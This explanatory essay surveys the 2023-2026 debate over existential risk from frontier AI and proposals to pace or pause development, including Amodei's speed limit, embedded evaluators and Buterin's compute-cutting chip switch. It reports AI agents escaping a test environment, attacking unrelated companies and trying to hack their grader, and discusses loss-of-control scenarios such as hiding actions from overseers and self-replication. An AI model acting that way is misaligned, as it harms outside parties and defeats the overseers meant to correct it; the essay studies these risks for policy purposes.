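# Whether current frontier AI poses an existential risk, and when a pause in development would be warranted

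## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and politicians have argued over whether the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems threaten human survival, and what would justify slowing or stopping the development of stronger ones. On 12 September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed slowing development, but not halting it. The essay that prompted them dealt mainly with models that nobody had yet built. Much of the disagreement arises because commentators often miss one of these two points.

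### Terms

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. The set of frontier models changes as the technology improves. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one in early 2023, but later systems have surpassed it. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line.

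Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A system can be misaligned without being hostile. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, and the agent learned to go to that spot rather than to seek the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

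Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system that acts against their wishes. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions for it. The system must have the necessary capabilities, such as planning over long periods and hiding its actions from overseers. It must tend to use them against people's wishes, because it is misaligned or because someone instructed it to. It must also have the opportunity. For example, an agent with access to cloud computing can try to copy itself to new machines, which a customer-service chatbot cannot do. Evidence that a model is misaligned therefore does not show by itself that anyone could lose control of it.

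Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm from which civilisation could recover, such as mass deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The popular word "doom" can refer to either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

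That looseness makes the best-known numbers in the debate hard to interpret. These are people's personal estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of an AI doomsday, and Axios lists several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99 percent, and Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, around 20. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a "catastrophic outcome" at 10 to 25 percent, but such an outcome might not count as existential under the definitions above. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone who offers such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they use terms differently, and nobody can say how much each contributes.

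### Three claims that people run together

The question "is AI an existential risk?" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- (a) A model in use today could end civilisation.
- (b) A model in use today could cause a catastrophe, or help someone cause one.
- (c) The present path of development will soon produce a model that could end civilisation.

People who want to slow development without stopping it, such as Amodei, worry about (b) now and treat (c) as a real possibility. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain who has proposed temporarily cutting the world's computing power, wants insurance against (c). People who want to stop now, such as Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assert (c) outright. Opponents of a coordinated slowdown either doubt (c) or fear something else more. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told Axios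 that he worries less about the specific risks others raise than about centralisation, in which only some people, businesses or countries have the most powerful AI.

None of them asserts (a). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which announced the most famous warning, attributes the risk of extinction to "advanced, future AI systems". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Soares, who is about as alarmed as anyone in the debate, on what "future AIs" might do once they can hide their tracks, replicate and improve themselves. The Anthropic researchers whose warnings made headlines in early September 2026 spoke of the next decade. Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99 percent is about AI in general and has no date.

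Direct assessments of present models point the same way, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. Agents at that time could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. They also could not reliably get past obstacles to self-replication, such as identity checks at cloud providers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment and into at least two outside companies, so some of the February evidence is out of date even if the conclusion still holds. Axios reached the same conclusion in September ("We're not there yet"), but it relied on the February report and so adds little independent support. Claim (a) still has no notable defender, so refuting it does not refute the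 leading pessimists.

Claim (b) differs in that some of the support for it comes from the developers. Bengio and colleagues record that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI found that Astra, a model it was preparing, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Claim (b) does not depend on misalignment or on a model escaping control. A model that does exactly what its user wants satisfies (b) if the user wants a weapon and the safeguards fail.

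The case for (c) is a forecast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that in 6 to 12 months a group of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet, causing damage that might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This would be a catastrophe on the definitions above, though press reports described it as a "doom scenario". It would come from agents more capable than those involved in the July incident, so it is neither (b) nor quite (c). It supports (c) only with Amodei's further claim that the possible damage would keep growing if models kept getting more powerful without the necessary safeguards. A reader can accept the forecast about the internet and still doubt that claim.

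Sceptics sometimes make the opposite mistake. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) tests the extinction argument against the record of 2023 to 2025. It finds no sustained recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next), no autonomous strategic awareness, and no lethal misalignment that resists correction, all of which the argument requires. This is a strong argument against (a) but a much weaker one against (c), which concerns what comes next. The record has also changed since then, and Amodei now says that recursive self-improvement is starting to happen across the industry.

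### What "pause" can mean

Proposals for restraint differ at least as much as the fears behind them, and five terms cover most of them.

- A pause is a halt, for a time, in training or developing more capable frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, asked for one of at least six months.
- Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A company that delays its next model until outside evaluators have confirmed that the last one is safe is pacing.
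- A soft pause is Buterin's idea: a means of cutting the world's available compute by about 90 to 99 percent for one to two years. Governments that used it after a serious warning sign would leave some AI running, but far less of it.
- A unilateral pause is a pause by one company or country, whatever the others do. OpenAI came close in August 2026, when, as Axios reported, it paused some model work over safety concerns days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down.
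- A conditional pause ends, or never starts, if others do not join. A company might promise, for instance, to stop training for six months provided that its three largest rivals make the same promise by a set date.

These can overlap, and pacing can also be conditional. Amodei says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also wants democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China, which is the time China would need to reach their present capability.

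### From the 2023 letter to September 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its letter on 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs would not act quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them. The request was narrower than much of the reaction suggested. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that AI research in general, and the use of products already on the market, could continue.

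More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company paused. A year later Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, wrote that the companies had if anything sped up. He could point to government action in the same twelve months: an executive order from President Biden on sharing safety test results, a declaration by 28 countries at the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain, and the European Parliament's passage of the EU AI Act. Aguirre helped found the institute that organised the letter, so his admission that it failed in its main aim is more credible than any claim he might make that it led to these measures, which may well have come anyway. Amodei still thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense, and compares it to trying to learn about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone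 to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study in the time gained.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The signatories include Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, as well as Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Leaders of Meta did not sign. The statement does not call for a pause or any other specific measure, which helps explain how people who were competing to build the technology could all sign it.

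The next large appeal, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, did make a demand. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The 2023 letter had named a fixed period and a specific model, whereas this prohibition has no end date and covers a kind of system that did not yet exist. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, denied that it was a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. The Future of Life Institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures, from people as far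 apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, and the total has since passed 134,000.

By the summer of 2026, AI companies and their employees were making appeals of their own. In June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever becomes necessary, but not asking for a slowdown now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Soares complained that the public could take the statement's phrase "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of test environments, when the signatories meant future AIs that might replace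 humanity. thezvi, who supported the statement, conceded that the wording was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", since fewer people would have signed a plainer text.

In the second week of September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that no other human activity was as dangerous as AI development. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that, to anyone who grasps the stakes, "racing forward at all costs seems absurd". Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) gives an hourly account of Saturday 12 September. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later Musk, whose company had been missing from the July statement, quoted it with the words "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the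 frontier", and in an interview released the same day he said he was putting off OpenAI's stock market listing because the company had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Hassabis called the essay's direction correct but said the details still needed work.

Mostly the details remained to be settled, and Berkowitz wondered whether the four even agreed on what "slow" means. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official who argues that slowing down only lets adversaries catch up, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to start pacing without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established firms to bend the rules in their favour. Altman partly answered him within days. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in admitting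 embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access, and that it did not need to wait for new legislation before addressing safety.

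## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Amodei bases his argument for pacing on two developments in 2026. In the September essay, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors. He thinks that this process, if unchecked, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces. The second development is OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents attacked several targets, including Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The damage was small, but Amodei was worried because the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance. Milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he wants every frontier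 company to act as if the July incident had been its own.

Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover within 6 to 12 months combines the two reasons, adding the capabilities he expects AI to gain to the misalignment of July. He says that a swarm of agents "could be capable" of the takeover through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller's command, but he gives no probability. The window runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can score the forecast yet. It may be hard to score even then, because it assumes that alignment and computer security will not improve much, and pacing is meant to improve them. If no botnet appears, people could still disagree about whether the precautions worked or there was never much danger.

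### What the extra time would be for

Amodei asks of any proposal to slow down, "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks nobody had a good answer in 2023, which is why he made the comparison with bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers build it badly. If slowing down gave researchers even a year or two to work on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

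This argument supports slowing now better than it justifies having done nothing in 2023. That year's open letter called for shared safety protocols and outside auditors. Nobody needed a capable model to start training auditors or drafting standards, both of which Amodei now wants done quickly.

The argument also depends on how well lessons from today's models apply to later ones. If a much more capable model fails in new ways, a year spent studying present failures would help less than hoped. A year or two may also be too short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, says that getting the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Nobody can measure how far alignment research still has to go, so both estimates rest mostly on judgment.

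Amodei's plan for gaining the time has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Each frontier company admits embedded evaluators, who check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

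Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. They come first in the plan because a competitor has little reason to rely on a promise to slow down if it cannot see whether anyone is keeping it. Amodei based the idea on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The second step needs help from governments because some of the useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products.

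### How Amodei's position changed during 2026

In January, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on. He preferred to deny those countries advanced chips, which would give democracies some room to build more carefully. This was consistent with how Anthropic had always justified its existence. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes the company describing itself as making "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

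By June, Amodei wanted binding rules, though he still did not call for slowing the growth of capabilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared AI models to aircraft, which regulators test before anyone may fly them. Qualified outsiders would test each model above a certain compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's deployment. He acknowledged that AI might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, which would call for stronger measures, but he did not want to adopt those before the evidence supported them.

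Three months later he was asking for a slowdown, and in November he wrote the outline of a law to produce one. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which appeared on 30 November, proposes five principles for legislation. They would bind only companies at or near the frontier, according to a summary by the technology writer Michael Parekh (*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026):

- Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
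- Government agencies, or private bodies that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit keeps new models from immediately improving the next ones.
- Capability thresholds stop the training or deployment of any model whose safety and security have not kept up with its abilities.

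The biggest change since June is where the controls apply. A test before release works for an aeroplane, which does nothing until it leaves the factory. But a frontier model can spend months inside the company that made it, writing code and running experiments for its successor, and a rule about releases would not cover that work. Anyone who accepts Amodei's first reason for pacing therefore has to support regulating what happens before release, as he was proposing by November.

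### The speed limit and the delayed training run

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have for years used AI models to write code that filters data, without causing concern. At the other extreme, models might build their own successors without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei calls this "full RSI", says that AI cannot do it yet but may be able to soon, and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to try. To separate the two, he proposes that a company that has trained a significantly more capable model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable. An agency could extend the wait substantially, and the company could still use older models for this work in the meantime. The wait would give people time to examine each new model before it influences the next.

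Parekh thinks this is the first such proposal from the head of a frontier company. Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety and security work but not for capabilities research. Reuters interpreted the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of investor pressure to keep up with rivals (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

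Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January. It has meanwhile found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to Parekh, dozens of technical staff have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and over 100 more are following.

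How much time does all this buy? The AI Futures Project has a model of AI progress that gives rough answers. Lifland reports these median estimates:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, and all of them have wide ranges. The forecasting model estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continued during those six weeks, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

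Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, calculates a larger total delay from the 14-day wait but is much angrier about it. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that we are six generations of models away from one that Anthropic could no longer stop. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days, assuming no progress happens while the company waits. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he revised the lower speed to 85 km/h.

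Both calculations measure delay, which is only part of what Anthropic says it wants. Fixing 18,000 security issues has some value even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as before. But in September Amodei spoke of gaining a year or two, and on the AI Futures Project's figures, even the longer wait he proposes for the law would gain only a few months. The rest would have to come from the capability thresholds, which depend on someone deciding when a model's safety has fallen behind its abilities. Lifland expects endless disputes over that decision because the science of risk assessment is so immature, and would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research.

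### Why Amodei still rejects a pause

In the November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that AI can be built safely.

These reasons are stronger objections to some kinds of pause than to others. The fear of authoritarian states is a strong reason for democracies not to pause alone, but it hardly applies if China joins them. The benefits of AI, which Amodei believes include cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, are a strong objection to a pause of decades but a weaker one to a pause of six months. The possibility of building AI safely is a reason not to give it up permanently, but not a reason to hurry. If safety work needs time, a temporary halt might be one way to provide it.

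Anthropic's own conduct blurs the line between slowing development and pausing it. The company postponed its next big training run and stopped releasing frontier models, which is close to a brief unilateral pause. This still counts as slowing because capabilities research continued throughout, but a longer postponement that also covered research would be a pause.

Amodei writes that if Anthropic no longer believed that AI can be built safely, "we would stop". This promise is weaker than it sounds, because it includes no test that would change Anthropic's mind and leaves the judgment to Anthropic. Even after a long series of accidents, a company could maintain that sufficiently careful people can build AI safely, blaming each accident on a mistake it will not repeat. The fifth principle, under which a company does not train or use a particular model until the model's safeguards catch up, would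 be much more binding if Congress made it law.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trouble lies in the belief that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, which he calls "the Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he objects that Amodei asserts the same of far more capable systems without arguing for it, and says Amodei has to assert it because nothing else would justify building them. This criticism of the essay seems right. Amodei shows convincingly that careful developers can lower the risk, but not that they can lower it enough. An opponent who thinks alignment is very hard will find little in either essay to change their mind.

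Instead of a pause, Amodei proposes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are workable and market forces then spread them to other companies. In hiring, for example, when a recruit picks Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, those companies take more interest in the practice. He admits that the method works best for whoever is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts that the hiring effect is real, but thinks the standards at the "top" are still far too low to justify the extra speed.

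### What the other company heads agreed to

Amodei received broad support in September, but most of it was unspecific. Altman has gone furthest among the heads of rival companies, by promising to admit embedded evaluators. Hassabis reserved judgment on the details, which involve the difficult choices. Musk agreed in three words and made no commitment for SpaceXAI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also agreed within hours, by Parekh's account. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, dissented. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, had told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might run away from it. This condition is easier to apply than Amodei's, because it concerns how a particular system behaves and does not require anyone to conclude that safe AI is impossible.

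Amodei differs from all of them in wanting a law with specific numbers in it. The closest the industry has come to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the same occasion to support building data centres faster. Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending steps like his own. Basu was less impressed, and in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), written for Axios, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police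 yourselves." The companies have so far agreed to audits but have not agreed to slow development.

### Whether embedded evaluators can check a company

The evaluator Amodei named in September is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models. Four days after the essay came out, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concluded that it is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away, and is too close to the company. METR itself had disclosed the kind of ties that would require an accountant to step aside if they were with a client: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

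A month later, Anthropic published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, with access like that of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can demand redactions within categories fixed in advance and decides what falls within them.

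These terms answer some of Gyges's objections, but not the one about authority. In Amodei's own plan, evaluators verify, assess and report, but the government holds the power to block a model. Until a law creates that power, a company that dislikes what its evaluators publish can ignore them or end the arrangement, with some damage to its reputation.

An early test came on 5 November, when METR, an outside organisation, reported on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its access for this work had begun in August, before the embedding. In a public report that month, Anthropic had put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read the private version, in which the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators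 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But METR publicly disagreed with the company on an important point, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

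Readers could not check the disagreement, though. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this made the work harder to verify. That is a respectable reason for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company guarding its trade secrets would give the same one, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can tell which motive applies.

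Anthropic is also bringing in a much larger firm, the consultancy Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it announced that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. This helps with the shortage of staff but does less for independence, since Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled who should pay them. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the system.

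### The companies' commercial interest

Anthropic profits from the technology it wants to slow down, and critics draw opposite conclusions from this. Sacks suspects the company wants rules in order to hold back competitors, while Häggström suspects it will never accept a slowdown that requires a serious sacrifice.

The details of the November essay count against Sacks. A company that wanted to use regulation to protect itself would ask Congress to override stricter state laws and to shield firms that comply from lawsuits. Amodei opposes both. He wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, agrees with him on both points. The rules would also spare the small firms that regulatory capture usually hurts, because they would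 apply only at the frontier. Part of the suspicion survives, however, because if all the leading companies slow down together, whoever is ahead stays ahead. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Häggström's charge is harder to dismiss. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally, but Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own and leaves a longer wait of 60 to 90 days to a law that would also bind its rivals. Amodei answers that even six weeks is a lot in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, though Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed.

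The pressure on the company has grown since September. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing, in November. Its shares fell below the offer price of $83 in the week before the second essay and rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, on the morning it appeared. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors expected the new measures to cost Anthropic much.

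## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for a temporary cut in computing power

Unlike Amodei, whose measures would slow frontier companies from now on, Vitalik Buterin would mostly leave developers alone until something goes badly wrong, and then switch off most of the world's AI chips at once. Buterin (2025) offered this plan in *d/acc*, a blog post of 5 January, as a fallback in case he became convinced that milder rules would not be enough.

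### Defensive acceleration and liability

The post's title stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The idea dates from Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023), written a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto calling for renewed enthusiasm about technology. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but thought that the direction of progress matters as well as its size. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect them, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a ruler who offers protection and then stays in power permanently.

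AI safety researchers replied that this might work over half a century, but not if superintelligence was about six years away. Buterin called this the most compelling criticism he had received. In his 2025 post, he therefore considered what regulation he would support if the risk was high and time was short.

Buterin would start with legal liability. He had defended SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train, but he came to think that it suited only the AI of its day. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model for about $6 million. Lawmakers can write a liability rule without predicting what a dangerous model will cost. Buterin would put liability on users where possible, because they decide what an AI system does, and also on the companies that build and offer the models, because many users could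 never pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, which would give them a reason to improve security beforehand. For example, if an AI system broke into a badly secured data centre and used it to attack a power grid, the data centre's owner would owe damages.

Liability does little to restrain armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe. It also relies on the threat of a later lawsuit, which is no use against a disaster that leaves no one to bring or face one. The soft pause is meant for that kind of danger.

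### How the soft pause would work

Buterin's proposed cut of 90 to 99 percent in computing power would begin when an almost superintelligent AI system started doing things that risked catastrophic damage. It would apply to industrial-scale hardware for one to two years. He aims for less than 100 percent because he wants to spare consumer devices such as laptops and avoid forcing harsh measures on small countries.

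Buterin thinks a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. He gives no evidence for that ratio, and some research takes time however urgently people work. He would use the time mostly for defense. An AI system might take over by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people, so he wants better computer security, protection against disease and more reliable public information. Amodei instead wants time to study frontier models, but a soft pause would interrupt much of that study because large models run on the chips it would switch off.

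Governments could build up the means in three stages:

1. They register industrial AI chips, so that they know how many exist and who owns them.
2. They verify where the chips are. One method is to time a chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away.
3. They require every new chip to contain a trusted component that shuts it down unless it receives signatures from three major international bodies each week. At least one of the three must have no military ties.

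The first two are existing proposals that Buterin cites, and they would help governments order a shutdown and check that it happened. He calls the third a more advanced approach. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. Each chip would store the public keys of the three bodies and check their signatures every week. Since a chip would need all three signatures to keep running, any one body could start a pause by ceasing to sign, without sending a command or finding any data centres.

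The same signatures would work on every chip in the world, so nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others. Buterin insists on this because he expects governments to add exceptions to a ban that relies only on law. A government would exempt its own armed forces, then the companies that work with them, and its rivals would do the same. Under his proposal, a general who wanted to keep a military system running would have to keep everyone else's running too. But the shutdown would also stop uses that nobody wants to stop, such as a hospital's diagnostic software if it ran in a data centre.

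Because the signatures are weekly, a chip that received them just before the bodies stopped signing could run for almost seven more days, which is a long time in the "fast-paced battle" that Buterin imagines between people and a runaway AI system. Daily signatures would shorten the wait, but then a one-day technical failure at any of the three bodies could shut down the world's data centres.

### How far a cut would set AI back

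A simple formula translates the size of a cut into years. Suppose that usable compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and that a pause reduces it to a fraction *f* of its present level. Usable compute is then back where it was this many years earlier:

setback = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*)

If compute grows fourfold a year, a 90 percent cut (*f* = 0.1) sets it back by 2.30/1.39, or about 1.7 years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that slower rate the setback would be longer, because the lost compute would have taken longer to accumulate.

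| Cut in usable compute | Setback at fourfold growth | Setback at 3.3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99 percent | 3.3 years | 3.9 years |

Based on Epoch AI's figure, a 90 percent cut in January 2027 would leave about as much working AI compute as the world had in early 2025. A 99 percent cut would reduce it to the level of early 2023, around the time of GPT-4.

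AI itself would not go back that far, because companies would still have the models they had already trained, and researchers would still have every improvement in algorithms since 2023. Researchers would also keep finding new improvements, though more slowly, because they need compute to test ideas. Lifland estimated the effect of Amodei's waits with a modified version of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. In that version, a tenfold cut in a company's research compute makes its progress about six times slower than if its compute had stayed level, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. A two-year pause would therefore allow about four months' worth of progress at the old level of compute and gain about 20 months. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect as the first, a 99 percent cut would slow progress about 36 times, and two years would bring less than a month's worth.

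These gains are large compared with the few months the AI Futures Project expects from Amodei's longer wait. They are also close to the year or two Amodei hopes to gain for alignment research, though that research would lose part of the time if the pause stopped the experiments.

The formula also doesn't cover what happens when the pause ends. The chips would be off but intact, and the next set of signatures would restart them all at once. If factories kept producing chips during a two-year pause and capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the world would have about 11 times as much compute at the end as at the start. Developers could then quickly make up some of the lost time. Restarting the chips in stages would make the increase more gradual, but that is difficult when a signature covers either all chips or none. The bodies might instead authorise every chip for only a few hours a day at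 first, which would keep the rule the same for everyone.

### Objections and replies

The most common complaint is that nobody could enforce such a cut. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes a user who called the idea "naive" without military enforcement, "which clearly won't happen". Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. That is fair, but it does not make this proposal any easier than the others. His design is a better answer, because once the chips contain the switch, the hardware stops by itself and a pause needs no soldiers. Governments would still have to make manufacturers install the switch and prevent anyone from removing it. In the 2025 post, he suggests random inspections to check.

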